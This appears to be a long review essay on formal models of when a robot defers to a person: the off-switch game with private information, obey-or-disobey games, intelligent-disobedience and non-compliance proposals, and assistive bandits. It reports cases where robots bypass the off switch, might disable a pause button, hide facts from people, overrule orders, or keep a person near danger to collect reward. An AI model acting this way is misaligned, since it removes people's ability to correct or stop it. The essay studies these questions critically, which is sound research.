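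Yudkowsky has the stronger argument on the narrow question of the switch. Russell's answer holds as long as the robot has little to learn except from the person's decision, or resisting her would have serious downsides.

### When each knows something the other does not

The person in the original game knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, kept her perfectly rational but gave each side private information. In their main example, a person wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the robot has either legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. She sees only the version and the robot sees only the code. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

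| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the robot always waits, she has to decide without knowing the code. The average payoff from letting it run is −1 on version 1.0, so she stops it, and 2 on version 2.0, so she lets it run. The pair earn an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The human and the robot do better if the robot runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. When it waits, she still allows the code on version 2.0 and stops it on version 1.0, so they earn an average of (3 − 1 + 5 + 0)/4 = 1.75. She makes no mistake in either case, but U depends on something she cannot see. She therefore can't always allow the action when U is positive and stop it when U is negative, so waiting no longer always gives the larger of U and 0.

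Garber and colleagues prove that if the person knows everything the robot knows, the robot can always wait without loss, and that if the robot knows everything she knows, it never needs to wait. Both results hold even if neither side knows the whole truth. Between these extremes, telling her more does not always make the robot wait more.

In a second version of the file game, the operating system is 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0. Running code A is worth 1, −2 and 3 on these versions respectively, and running code B is worth −5, 3 and 3. If she can see only the first digit of the version, the robot does best by always waiting, and they earn 1 on average. If she can see the whole number, always waiting earns 1.17, but running code A without asking and waiting only with code B earns 1.33. She then knows that the robot has B whenever it waits, so she can block B on version 1.0, where it would lose 5, and allow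 it on the other two.

Letting the robot describe everything it has seen solves the problem, but a limited channel can make it wait for the human less often. Garber and colleagues give an example in which the robot makes one of three observations. With no messages, it always waits. With a choice of two messages, it uses them to report the two observations where a mistake would do the most harm, and acts without asking on the third. With three messages, it can always wait again. (With the payoffs as printed, the two-message plan only ties with always waiting, at 9.75. Raising one payoff by half breaks the tie, 9.875 to 9.75.) The third observation can be arbitrarily common, so going from no messages to a choice of two can take the robot from always waiting to almost never waiting.

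These results assume that the person works out what the robot's waiting implies. Many people would not, so Garber and colleagues also studied a person who ignores it. The robot can still wait less when she knows more. More information can also leave her worse off. In one example, the pair earn 0.5 when she sees a blurred version of the facts and 0.33 when she sees them clearly. A robot that controlled what she saw would therefore have a reason to hide facts about the world from her, though it may still be reasonable to hope that the robot would not mislead her about her own preferences.

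The best defence of a robot that bypasses the switch here is that it does so for the human's benefit, since the payoffs are hers. Garber and colleagues answer that a payoff function may not capture everything she cares about, so a higher payoff in the model may not make her better off. They leave open how often examples like theirs occur in practice.

### What the signalling games restore

In the version by Benavoli and colleagues, the person sends the robot a message listing her choices before the robot moves. In their example, she compares risotto recipes with different amounts of butter, and the robot uses her comparisons to estimate how much she likes each amount, with a margin of error. It then compares a new recipe with the best one she knows, and can cook the new recipe, do nothing, or leave the decision to her. The person has bounded rationality, which here works much like noisy rationality.

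If the person is fully rational, the robot again provably always stays under her supervision, and she gains nothing by lying in her message. If her rationality is bounded, the proven result is weaker. The robot will leave its switch working only if it represents its own uncertainty about her tastes, which a model that produces a single best guess, as standard neural networks do, does not. Even this uncertainty is not sufficient, so the robot is no longer guaranteed to stay under the supervision of a fallible person. The game also assumes that both sides know the robot's initial belief and how noisy the person's choices are. Carey and Neth doubt that designers will have this kind of knowledge.

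*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) extends the game to options that a person cannot rank. Suppose one hotel is quiet and another is central, and she finds neither better nor the two equally good. If the robot makes her choose, she may pick the quiet one today and the central one tomorrow. The paper proves that she will then look error-prone to a robot that assumes she can rank everything, and the guarantee for rational people no longer holds. To restore it, the robot has to accept "I can't choose" as an answer. That means dropping completeness, the assumption that any two options can be ranked or tied, and a robot without it will sometimes have no single best action.

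Thornley had proved that a robot discriminating enough to be useful will often have a preference about whether someone presses its shutdown button, and will then try to prevent or cause the press. Benavoli and colleagues avoid this in their last change by putting a shutdown instruction strictly ahead of the task, as *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* does. This means giving up the Archimedean property, under which enough of a small good can outweigh a large one, so no task could be valuable enough to justify ignoring the instruction. They admit that a robot would find such a ranking hard to learn from people's choices, so designers would probably have to build it in, which is part of the job that learning was supposed to take over.

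### Which failures weaken the incentive and which reverse it

A useful test is whether the robot would wait again if the person stopped making mistakes.

| What changes | What it blocks in the proof | If she makes no mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| She sometimes errs, or the robot mishears her | She chooses by the sign of U | The robot waits |
| Asking has a cost | Waiting is never worse | It waits if the cost is below the incentive |
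| The robot is averse to information | More information never hurts | It waits if it has to accept her answer |
| She cannot rank some options | U has a definite sign | It waits if she can say so |
| The robot's reward function is wrong | The robot allows for a bad action | It may still bypass her |
| The robot can learn in other ways | There is no fourth move | It may still bypass her |
| The robot has private information | She chooses by the sign of U | It may still bypass her |

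The first four changes gradually weaken the robot's incentive to defer, and reverse it only past some cut-off. The cut-off can be very low if the robot is confident, but a designer who knows how often people err and how much utility is lost by asking can estimate it.

The last three can reverse the incentive no matter how well she chooses. Private information is the mildest, since the robot can fix it by telling her everything it knows. A wrong reward function is the worst, because the robot uses that function to calculate whether to wait, and the calculation doesn't reveal the error.

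## When does a robot serve a person better by disobeying?

In the off-switch game, the robot starts with a belief about what the person wants. Milli and colleagues point out that a real robot would have to form that belief by watching her. In their obey-or-disobey game, the robot learns what she wants from her orders, then has to decide whether to keep following them.

Whether a robot should obey depends on the case. A self-driving car could ignore a toddler's commands, but it should still give way to an adult owner who takes over because it is driving too fast in the snow. The idea of looking past the literal instruction dates back at least to 1970, when "Do What I Mean" software corrected programming errors by working out what the programmer had intended.

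### The game

When rounds are independent, the robot can do no better than choose the action that looks best in the current round. In a more general version of the game, it might accept a worse result now to reach a situation where the person's orders would teach it more.

In round n she orders action oₙ and the robot takes action aₙ. Writing R for the reward, the two measures are

obedience = P(aₙ = oₙ)

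autonomy advantage Δₙ = E[R(aₙ) − R(oₙ)].

A robot that follows every order has an obedience of 1 and an advantage of 0, because it does exactly as well as the person would by deciding for herself. It can do better only by sometimes disobeying.

Suppose a person wants either A or B, the same one every day, and the robot initially considers A and B equally likely. She orders the right one 80% of the time, and her mistakes are independent of each other. She orders A, then A again, then B. Each order multiplies the odds on whatever she named by four, so the odds on A go from 1:1 to 4:1, then to 16:1, then back to 4:1. The robot is still 80% sure that she wants A, so on the third day it brings her A even though she asked for B.

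On the first two days the robot cannot improve on her orders. (If they disagree, the odds are even and it loses nothing by following the latest.) On the third day it goes with the majority, which is right

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6%

of the time. If the right item is worth 1 to her and the wrong one 0, the autonomy advantage is 0.096. The robot disobeys the third order 16% of the time. In 12.8% of all cases this corrects a mistake, and in 3.2% it spoils a correct order. With five orders the majority is right 94.2% of the time. In the long run the robot knows what she wants, so its advantage rises to 0.2 and its obedience falls to 80%.

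All of this depends on her tastes staying fixed, as the game assumes. If her preference had a 20% chance of switching between one order and the next, the same three orders would imply only a 41% probability that she prefers A, and the robot should bring her B. A robot that assumes fixed tastes treats a change of mind as a mistake and keeps overruling her until she has ordered B as often as A.

### Why the ideal robot never does worse than obeying

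Milli and colleagues prove that the pattern in this example holds in general. Because the reward is a weighted sum of features, the expected reward of an action depends only on the average weights under the robot's belief. The ideal robot updates its belief correctly, calculates those averages and uses them to pick the action with the highest expected reward. Her order is one of the actions it could pick, so the action it picks has at least as high an expected reward as her order, and Δₙ is never negative.

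The ideal robot is fully obedient only if the person is rational. If she makes mistakes, the robot eventually learns her true weights, as long as its initial belief doesn't rule them out, and it will then correct her. If the robot knows that she never makes mistakes, her latest order must be the best action under every set of weights that the robot still considers possible. The order is then also the best action on average, so the robot obeys.

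This is consistent with the block-building game of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, in which a robot could build the wrong shape whatever a perfectly rational person did. In that game, she could only place a block herself and leave the robot to guess what she was building. An order specifies the action the robot should take, so a robot that believes she is rational can follow it without knowing why she gave it.

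Other robots do as well as the ideal one in the long run if their estimates converge to her true weights. They then obey only optimal orders and reach the largest possible advantage, which is the average gap in value between the best action and the one she orders. This gap is wider when her orders are worse. With a person who is right only 60% of the time, the advantage can eventually reach 0.4, twice as much as with the person in the example. But the robot also learns less from her orders, so after three of them its advantage is only 0.048, half as much as with the more reliable person.

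The same happens in simulations by Milli and colleagues in which the person chooses among 10 actions with 10 features each. They drew the weights and features at random from a standard normal distribution and set the noise level β to 2. On average, a perfect order is worth about 4.7 and a random one 0. Over 100 rounds, the robot's advantage rose towards its maximum, which is at most a little under 1.6, while its obedience fell towards the share of the person's orders that were optimal. They also varied β from 1 to 10. With noisier people, the robot's eventual advantage was larger but took longer to reach. At β = 10 the maximum advantage is nearly 4, because the person's orders are not much better than random. Milli and colleagues have published a notebook for rerunning the experiments.

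### Maximum likelihood and Bayes

The ideal robot would average over every possible set of weights, but that can take a lot of computation in complex settings. Milli and colleagues therefore simulated a robot that uses the maximum-likelihood estimate, which is the set of weights under which the person's orders so far are most probable. A robot that uses this estimate ignores any initial belief about what people tend to want.

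A robot that estimates a person's weights by finding the ones that make her orders most probable will follow her first order if any set of weights would make that order the best action, because the order is then the best action under the weights it finds. Larger weights always fit a single order slightly better, so the designer has to cap their size. Milli and colleagues prove that no robot that acts on an estimate of her weights is more obedient to a first order than this one.

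A person can order something that is not the single best action under any weights. Suppose three coffees score −1, 0 and 1 for strength, and each has the same score for temperature. The middle coffee is never the single best choice, whatever weights she gives the two features, so neither the maximum-likelihood robot nor the ideal one would bring it. If she likes her coffee medium, a weighted sum of these features cannot represent her taste, and she will never get the coffee she orders.

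The Bayesian robot may also refuse a first order that does make sense. Suppose it starts 90% sure that she wants A, and her first order is for B. If it thinks she is right 80% of the time, the odds on A drop from 9:1 to 9:4. It is still 69% sure of A, so it disobeys. If it thinks she is right 95% of the time, it is only 32% sure of A, so it obeys. The switch from disobeying to obeying comes at 90%. The maximum-likelihood robot brings B in both cases. As long as it thinks she is right more often than wrong, it brings whatever she has ordered most often.

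A maximum-likelihood robot generally acts the same even if it assumes the wrong value for the noise parameter β. A person's choices cannot reveal the overall scale of her values, so assuming twice the true β changes only the scale of the robot's estimated weights and leaves its ranking of the actions the same. Milli and colleagues suggest that designers may prefer the maximum-likelihood robot to the ideal robot for this reason.

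But the maximum-likelihood robot ignores its initial belief even when that belief is well founded. If the robot in the last example had good reason to be 90% sure of A, it was right to disobey the person, and the maximum-likelihood robot would have made her worse off. The maximum-likelihood robot is also protected only against a wrong estimate of how noisy her choices are. If her mistakes follow some other pattern, such as repeatedly forgetting that one option exists, both robots can learn the wrong weights. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that people are not truly noisily rational, which limits what any robot can infer from their choices.

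### When the robot's list of features is incomplete

A robot can also be wrong about which qualities matter to her. Suppose she gives temperature a weight of 2 and strength a weight of 1, but the robot tracks only strength. For a week all the coffee is equally hot. She orders the strongest each time, and the robot learns that she likes strong coffee. Then she chooses between a strong, cold coffee, worth 1 to her, and a weak, hot one, worth 2, and orders the weak one. The robot takes this for a mistake and brings her the strong one, so she gets a coffee worth 1 instead of 2.

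An extra feature does much less harm. If the robot also tracks the colour of the cup, it may at first infer that she chose a coffee for its cup. That only adds a possible explanation for her order, and so another reason to follow it. As the robot sees more of her orders, its estimate of the weight she gives to colour shrinks towards zero.

Milli and colleagues simulated robots that considered between 1 and 20 features while serving a person who cared about 10. Robots with too few features obeyed less than they should have, and some did worse than if they had always obeyed. Robots with too many obeyed more than necessary early on, but eventually reached the full advantage over always obeying.

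The reason is partly geometric. A robot with one feature can rank the ten actions only by that feature, in either direction, so only the actions with the highest and lowest values can be best. It will refuse an order for any of the other eight, whatever it has learned. With nine or more features, each of the ten actions is best under some set of weights.

More experience does not solve the problem. Even after it has learned everything it can, a robot with one of the ten features earns her about 1.2 per round, while obeying her orders would have earned more than 3. Milli and colleagues warn that the autonomy advantage can become "the rebellion regret". They advise designers to include too many features rather than too few. Other researchers have since used robot arms to test the effects of missing features.

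"Should Robots be Obedient?" also proposes a way for the robot to detect that its list of features is incomplete. During a trial period, the robot obeys every order and checks whether a maximum-likelihood robot would have obeyed that order had it been the person's first. If the list is right, the maximum-likelihood robot should obey nearly every time. If the maximum-likelihood robot would have disobeyed too often, the robot concludes that its list is probably incomplete and goes on obeying. Otherwise it begins to act on its own estimates of what the person wants. With a trial period of ten orders, this robot did better than one without a trial when features were missing, and just as well when none were. The trial doesn't reduce the advantage that a robot with the right features eventually reaches.

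The test works only if she has many actions to choose from. When there are just two, the robot can explain either order with a single feature on which they differ, so it always passes. The coffee robot that ignored temperature would pass in a house where she only chose between two cups. In the simulated game, a robot with nine of the ten features would also pass, but the missing feature matters little there, because the robot eventually earns her about 4.5 per round, close to the maximum of 4.7.

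### When the robot can see a danger

So far the robot has disobeyed because it doubts that the person ordered what she really wants. A robot might also disobey because it sees a danger that she can't, as a guide dog refuses to cross the road when it sees a car coming. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models this kind of refusal. The person proposes an action, and the robot either lets it happen or blocks it. If the robot blocks it, nothing changes and she proposes again. Some actions reach her goal, some would harm her and some do neither. She knows which actions reach the goal but can't tell the harmful ones from the harmless ones that don't reach it, while the robot can tell all three kinds apart. The game ends when she reaches the goal or comes to harm.

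| Her proposal | Robot obeys: her payoff, robot's payoff | Robot disobeys: her payoff, robot's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal | 1, 0 | 0, −1 |
| Harms her | −1, −1 | 0, 1 |
| Does neither | 0, 0 | 0, −1 |

In a single round, the robot does best by blocking harmful actions and allowing everything else. As in the off-switch game with private information, it should sometimes overrule even a perfectly rational person. In Milli and colleagues' game, by contrast, the robot always obeys a rational person, because she already knows everything that matters.

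The two players also have separate rewards, and the robot earns nothing when she reaches her goal. Hornig and Mirsky see this as an advantage, because the robot can concentrate on safety without knowing her goal. But over many rounds it creates a problem they call a safety trap, a set of situations in which no action reaches the goal and every harmless action leads to another situation in the set. Inside a trap, the robot can keep earning 1 for each harmful proposal it blocks, while she never reaches her goal.

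Hornig and Mirsky argue that a person who plans ahead can avoid the traps. When she has an action that reaches the goal, she can keep proposing it. The robot is penalized 1 for each refusal, so it complies. Reasoning backwards from there, they conclude that with optimal play she always reaches the goal if a safe path exists.

That is less reassuring when she is still several steps from the goal and cannot tell which steps are safe. Suppose she picks at random among three steps, one safe and two harmful. A robot that blocks all of them earns an average of a third of a point per round for as long as she keeps trying. If it allows the safe step, it earns nothing more once she reaches the goal. She could try to get past the robot by repeating one proposal, but if that proposal is harmful, the robot will block it forever. Rewarding a robot for each danger it averts gives it a reason to keep her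 close to danger, which it would not have if it shared her reward.

The game also assumes that the surroundings stay the same and the robot never misjudges a danger. Hornig and Mirsky offer it as a test bed for training robots and for studying how people react when a machine overrules them, but they report no training runs or user study.

### How much disobedience should designers allow?

In the long run, Milli and colleagues want robots to decide intelligently when to follow orders. But they want robots to err on the side of obedience until designers have better models of people.

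Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, argues that a machine that only follows instructions can contribute less to a team and may do harm. Mirsky says a robot should decide whether to refuse by starting from a standing goal, such as keeping its owner safe. It should then work out what she wants at the moment and how she plans to get it, and check whether the plan fits both goals. If it doesn't, the robot can suggest another plan, ask her a question or, if necessary, override her. For example, a guide robot might find that the next turn its owner asks for is safe but leads to a crossing she cannot manage. It can keep her safe and still get her where she wants to go by suggesting another route at once.

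Some of Mirsky's examples are more convincing than others. A robot vacuum that refuses to continue because a small animal is in its path acts on a fact its owner may have missed. A grammar checker that corrects a critical error in a legal document after the user has dismissed the suggestion is a weaker example. The user has already considered the correction and rejected it, perhaps because the odd wording is deliberate. If the checker tracks only grammar, it makes the same mistake as the coffee robot that tracked only strength.

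Mirsky sets three conditions for robot disobedience: research should begin with robots that fully share their team's objectives, designers should define clearly when a robot may act alone, and humans should keep ultimate control. The first condition assumes that value alignment is already solved. Mirsky also warns that people could exploit a machine's capacity to disobey by persuading it to override its own safeguards.

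Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, agree that machines must sometimes refuse, but argue that a refusal is irresponsible unless the machine can justify it and people can overrule it in at least some cases. Anyone who overrules the machine has to show that they have the authority to do so and accept liability for the result. Whether they may do so depends on the machine's reason:

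| Reason for refusing | Can the user overrule it? |
|---|---|
| The task is impossible | No |
| Danger to the user | Yes |
| Danger to the surroundings, including other people | No |
| Danger to the machine | In an emergency |
| The task is unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes |
| The machine has more important work, or another machine will do the task | In an emergency |

The main principle behind the table is consent. A person can usually accept a risk to herself, but not on behalf of a worker standing nearby. Slavkovik and colleagues do not apply this consistently. In one of their examples, a robot refuses to send phishing emails. Because its objection is ethical, the table would let the user overrule it, even though the people who would receive the emails have not consented. They also contradict themselves about danger to the user. The table lets her overrule the robot, but elsewhere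 they say she should not be able to when obeying would seriously harm her, as when a robot guide dog sees a driver running a red light.

Requiring reasons would still help with the fault that Milli and colleagues found most damaging. If the coffee robot tells her that it is bringing the strong coffee because she usually orders it, she can reply that the strong coffee is cold. If the robot can add temperature to its list, her reply corrects its model. She couldn't make this correction if the robot swapped the cups without telling her.

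A robot could also ask before it disobeys, which neither game allows. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, design a robot that tries to increase people's ability to reach many possible goals, without guessing which goal they have. In a minimal version with a human error rate of 10%, the robot asks for confirmation twice and then obeys. It has to obey eventually, because otherwise the person would not have the choice. The robot in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) also asks for confirmation because a command might be a mistake. This kind of objective doesn't guarantee obedience in general. Heitzig and Potham note that a robot might disable its pause button if it judges that it empowers people greatly.

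In the example with the orders A, A and B, the robot could ask the person whether she meant B. If her answers are as unreliable as her orders, asking once could not improve its choice, because a second "B" would only make A and B equally likely. Asking twice would raise its chance of being right from 80% to 89.6%. If people answer direct questions more carefully than they give routine orders, one question might be enough.

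A robot has the strongest case for refusing when it knows of a danger that the person has missed, especially if other people would be harmed. Its case is much weaker when it relies only on its own estimate of the person's tastes, because she knows those better, the robot cannot easily tell whether its list of features is complete, and asking her is usually easy. The toddler in the self-driving car is an exception, because asking again would not help.

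In *When Robots Say No*, Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025) found that participants trusted a robot more when it refused a clearly risky order than when it obeyed. They gave 54 people ten written scenarios, such as one in which a robot is told to carry a crate that is too heavy for it. On a seven-point scale, trust averaged 2.84 when the robot complied, 6.11 when it refused and expressed concern, and 6.20 when it refused and offered a safer alternative. The participants were mostly from Ukraine, with an average age of 22. Every refusal came with an explanation, so the study cannot show how much the explanations mattered. It also cannot show how people react when a robot is wrong to refuse, because all the orders were dangerous.

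Kuzmenko and Shvai also trained simulated robots that could comply, refuse, ask for clarification or propose an alternative. With simulated people like those in training, the robots' compliance led to harm in 1.3% to 1.9% of risky commands, and they refused about 14 to 17 times per episode. When the researchers introduced unfamiliar kinds of people and disturbed the robots' information, harm rose to between 8.3% and 11.4%, and refusals to between 25 and 31. Refusing more often did not make up for the poor fit between the robots' training and the people they served. Even in familiar conditions, removing the options to ask and to propose alternatives raised the basic robot's harm rate from 1.7% to 5.0%.

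## Can a robot help someone who is still learning what they like?

When a robot doubts an order, asking the person what she really wants doesn't help if she has yet to find out. The off-switch game and the obey-or-disobey game both assume that she knows her own reward function from the start. In 2017 Hadfield-Menell and Lawrence Chan, then an intern at the same Berkeley research centre, set out to drop that assumption, which Chan calls "very weird" in *Post mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper 7 years later* (2026). His example is durian, a fruit so divisive that it is hard to predict whether you will like it before you try it.

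In the assistive bandit, a person requests an arm, the robot pulls that arm or another, and only she sees the reward. The arms' average payoffs never change. The robot can always do as well as she would alone by pulling whatever she requests, so the question is when it can do better. That looks hard because the robot observes only her requests and its own pulls.

### Helping someone who already knows

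Chan and colleagues start with an easy case. Suppose the person knows which arm is best but sometimes asks for another by mistake, and her mistakes in different rounds are independent. The robot can then pull whichever arm she has requested most often. If f* is the probability that she requests the best arm, fᵢ the probability that she requests arm i, and μ* and μᵢ the average payoffs of those arms, the total expected regret is at most

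Σ (μ* − μᵢ) / (√f* − √fᵢ)²,

where the sum runs over all the arms except the best one.

In a game with two arms whose average rewards are 0.8 and 0.5, a person asks for the better arm 80% of the time. A robot that grants every request loses an average of 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 per round compared with always pulling the better arm. That adds up to 3 after 50 rounds and keeps growing. A robot that pulls the most requested arm loses an average total of at most 1.5, however long the game lasts. If she asks for the better arm only 60% of the time, that limit rises to about 15, because it takes more requests to show a clear favourite.

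In an ordinary bandit, no player can do this well, because for any strategy there are some sets of arms on which expected regret grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds. The assistive bandit with a learner is no easier than the ordinary one, since the robot can't get more information about the arms than a player who sees every reward.

Chan and colleagues therefore begin with a modest standard of success called consistency. A player or a team is consistent if its average regret per round shrinks towards zero. A robot that pulls the most-requested arm forms a consistent team with anyone who requests the best arm more often than any other.

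### How a robot can lock a learner into the wrong arm

The same robot can fail with a person who is still learning. Suppose she knows that one arm always gives a reward of 0.5. A second arm, which she has never tried, gives 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, so it is better by 0.2 on average. She is a greedy learner. She tries the new arm once, then always requests whichever arm has the higher average so far, staying with the new one if they tie. The robot pulls the arm she has requested most often, or the one she requested most recently if two arms tie.

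In round one she requests the new arm and the robot pulls it. With probability 0.3 it pays nothing. The new arm's average is then 0, so in round two she requests the familiar arm. Each arm now has one request, so the robot follows the latest one and pulls the familiar arm. She learns nothing more about the new arm and has no reason to request it again, so from then on they lose 0.2 per round. The expected long-run loss is therefore at least 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 per round.

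That figure is a minimum because a later run of bad luck can have the same effect. Counting those cases, the pair get stuck about 33% of the time and lose about 0.067 per round.

Her own requests are partly responsible for the loss. If the robot simply granted them, she would abandon the new arm for good as soon as its failures outnumbered its successes, which happens with probability 0.3/0.7, or 43%. Her average loss would be 0.086 per round. The most-requested-arm robot does slightly better because, after a few early successes, it keeps pulling the new arm for a while even when she has begun to doubt it. But her average loss per round still never falls to zero, which a better robot could avoid.

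Chan and colleagues prove the general version of this, that a greedy learner and a robot that pulls her most-requested arm can be inconsistent. The robot wrongly treats her requests as those of an expert who sometimes slips. An expert's slips cancel out over time because they are independent, but a learner's mistakes reinforce themselves because a wrong belief about an arm stops her from collecting the evidence that would correct it. For example, she may request the familiar arm a hundred times because of one unlucky pull of a different arm.

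### Exploring on her behalf

The robot can help a person who is stuck on one arm by pulling the neglected arms itself. Chan and colleagues prove that this works for any noisily greedy learner, meaning someone who requests the arm with the best average so far more often than any other arm. The robot reserves certain rounds for exploring and pulls the most requested arm in the rest. Every arm must get an unlimited number of exploring rounds in the long run, but the share of rounds spent exploring must shrink to zero.

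For example, the robot could explore in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, pulling each arm in turn. That uses 10 of the first 100 rounds, but only 100 of the first 10,000. The person sees the rewards from these pulls, even if the robot does not, so her average for each arm approaches the true value and she comes to request the best arm most often.

In the obey-or-disobey game, a robot disobeys because it thinks it knows what the person wants, but here it disobeys so that she can find out what she wants. For example, the owner of the desk might ask for her papers to go in the tray and find them by the lamp, even though the robot has no opinion about which place is better.

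This guarantee is weak, though, because consistency does not limit how long the correction takes. If she has already asked for the familiar arm 200 times, the robot will keep pulling it in ordinary rounds until she has asked for the better arm as many times.

### A poor strategy that is easy to help

Chan and colleagues show that a better learner does not always make a better partner for a robot. Their example uses a simple rule called win-stay-lose-shift, in which each arm gives a reward of either 1 or 0. The person requests the same arm again after a reward of 1, and picks one of the others at random after a 0.

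On her own, she would do badly with this rule because she never settles on one arm. With two arms that pay 80% and 40% of the time, she leaves the better arm after 20% of pulls and the worse one after 60%. In the long run she spends a quarter of her rounds on the worse arm, so she loses an average of 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1 per round compared with always pulling the better one.

If the robot knows her rule, it can work out the last reward exactly from each request. Suppose the robot has just pulled arm 2. If she now requests arm 2, the reward was 1, and if she requests any other arm, it was 0. The robot then has the same information as a player who sees every reward, so it can choose arms by the best known bandit strategy rather than by her requests. The pair can therefore match the lowest regret that any player could achieve alone.

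A person could do equally well by using her requests purely as a code, with arm 1 meaning "I got a reward" and arm 2 meaning "I didn't". The advantage of win-stay-lose-shift is that someone might plausibly follow it without meaning to send a message. The exact match depends on rewards being all or nothing. If an arrangement of her desk could be anywhere from awful to excellent, her choice to stay or shift would reveal only part of what she felt.

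Her requests can carry this much information because the robot decides which arm to pull, so she gives up no reward by making them. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac study a related class of games in which a person already knows her goal and can signal it without giving up any value. The robot first calculates how she would act alone and how a naive robot would respond. It then predicts which actions she would choose if she expected that response, and uses those predictions to interpret her behaviour. They prove that one round of this reasoning is enough to find the best possible pair of strategies. The amount of computation grows only in proportion to the number of goals times the number of actions each side has.

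### How much her requests must reveal

Chan and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to every kind of learner. It uses mutual information, which measures in bits how much one thing tells you about another. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely. Suppose there are N arms, each equally likely to be the best, and the robot pulls a wrong arm in round t with probability at most f. Then her requests up to that round must contain at least

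(1 − f) log₂ N − 1

bits of information about which arm is best. The proof uses Fano's inequality, a standard result that limits how accurately anyone can guess something from incomplete evidence.

Identifying the best of four arms takes 2 bits. For the robot to be wrong no more than 5% of the time, her requests must supply at least 0.95 × 2 − 1 = 0.9 bits. This formula is a deliberately loose simplification of Fano's inequality, which gives a minimum of 1.63 bits for the same four arms. With only two arms, the simplified formula sets no minimum.

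A person can't pass on what she hasn't learned, so a corollary applies the same minimum to the information her requests carry about the rewards she has seen. The robot therefore has to let her try enough arms to have something to report, and it has to interpret her reports. If it always pulls the arm it currently estimates is best, she may not try enough arms, and Chan and colleagues conclude that such a simple strategy cannot reach the logarithmic regret of a good bandit player.

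### What the simulations found

To see how much help is possible in practice, Chan and colleagues simulated games with four arms and 50 rounds. Each arm paid 1 with some probability and 0 otherwise, and they drew those probabilities evenly between 0 and 1. The best of four such arms pays 0.8 on average, so pulling arms at random would give a regret of 15. They simulated five kinds of learner:

- **Noisily greedy.** She requests the arm with the best average so far 90% of the time, and a random arm otherwise.
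- **Win-stay-lose-shift.** She follows the rule described above.
- **Thompson sampling.** She requests each arm with the probability that it is the best, given what she has seen.
- **Upper credible limit.** She favours arms that might plausibly turn out to be very good, with some noise. Researchers have used this strategy as a model of how people play bandits.
- **Gittins index.** She follows the optimal strategy for an endless game in which later rewards count for less.

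The simulations also included a noisy expert, who knows the best arm from the start, requests it 90% of the time, and otherwise picks at random.

The robot was a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one round to the next. Each round, the network took in which arm was pulled last and the person's new request, and produced a probability for each arm. Chan and colleagues trained a separate network for each kind of person, over 100 batches of 5,000 games. The training program used the simulated rewards to improve the network, but never included them in the network's input.

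Over 100,000 games, the robots reduced the average regret of all four learners that had room to improve. Win-stay-lose-shift improved the most. With help, its regret fell by about half to 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted strategy. This agrees with the theorem that a perfect robot would close the gap completely.

The Gittins player earned 0.71 less reward with the robot's help than without it. A robot that granted every request would have caused no loss, so the training had not found the best robot. Chan recalls confirming with a conventional solver that the trained networks were optimal in some settings. Where they weren't, a robot could achieve larger gains than those reported.

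Chan and colleagues then measured how much a learner's first five requests revealed about the best arm. Across a dozen strategies, the correlation between this information and the regret with help was −0.82, so learners whose requests revealed more were easier to help. Several of the dozen were versions of the same two strategies with different amounts of randomness, so the correlation is weaker evidence than it would be from twelve unrelated strategies. Within each of those two families, though, the team also did better when the learner was less random.

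### When the robot misjudges how she learns

All these robots had been trained for the strategy the person was using. Chan and colleagues also paired each robot with people using strategies it had not been trained for. The table shows how much reward the robot added over 50 rounds, compared with the person playing alone.

| How she actually learns | Robot trained for noisily greedy | Win-stay-lose-shift | Thompson | Upper credible limit | Gittins | Noisy expert |
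|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisily greedy | 2.13 | −0.60 | −2.18 | −2.20 | −0.11 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 0.94 | 3.75 | 0.80 | 0.10 | −2.21 | −1.97 |
| Thompson | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.44 | −1.53 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit | 1.76 | −1.19 | 2.51 | 2.43 | 0.74 | 1.28 |
| Gittins | −1.09 | −0.28 | −0.77 | −0.85 | −0.71 | −1.50 |

A robot trained to help an expert made four of the five learners worse off than they would have been alone. Robots trained with the correct model of how the person learns helped four of the five, while those trained for a different kind of learner helped in 9 of 20 pairings. So modeling the person as a learner works better than assuming she is an expert, but it doesn't ensure that the robot will help her.

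Some wrong assumptions about how a person learns are safer than others. The robot trained for a noisily greedy person helped every learner except the Gittins player, who needs no help. The noisily greedy person, however, gained only from the robot trained for her. In Chan and colleagues' figures, the robot trained for the Gittins player hurt everyone except the upper-credible-limit player, who gained 0.74, although they say it hurt everyone.

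A separate test of the inverse bandit, in which the robot only watches, shows why the expert assumption is so harmful. Chan and colleagues measured how much belief a robot gave to the arms' true payoffs after five requests, on a scale where 0 is what it gave before seeing any. The scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.95 when the robot had the right model of the learner, and from −0.30 to 0.20 when it assumed it was watching a noisy expert. Under the expert assumption, the scores for three of the five learners were negative, which means the robot would have had a better estimate if it had ignored the person.

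### Explore, observe, exploit

In two variations, the robot doesn't intercept her requests. In one, she and the robot take turns pulling arms. In the other, the robot moves first in each round and either pulls an arm itself or lets her pull one, so it learns about her only when it gives up control. In both variations, the robots still helped the noisily greedy, win-stay-lose-shift and upper-credible-limit players. But win-stay-lose-shift became much less appealing, because every uninformed "shift" now led to a real pull.

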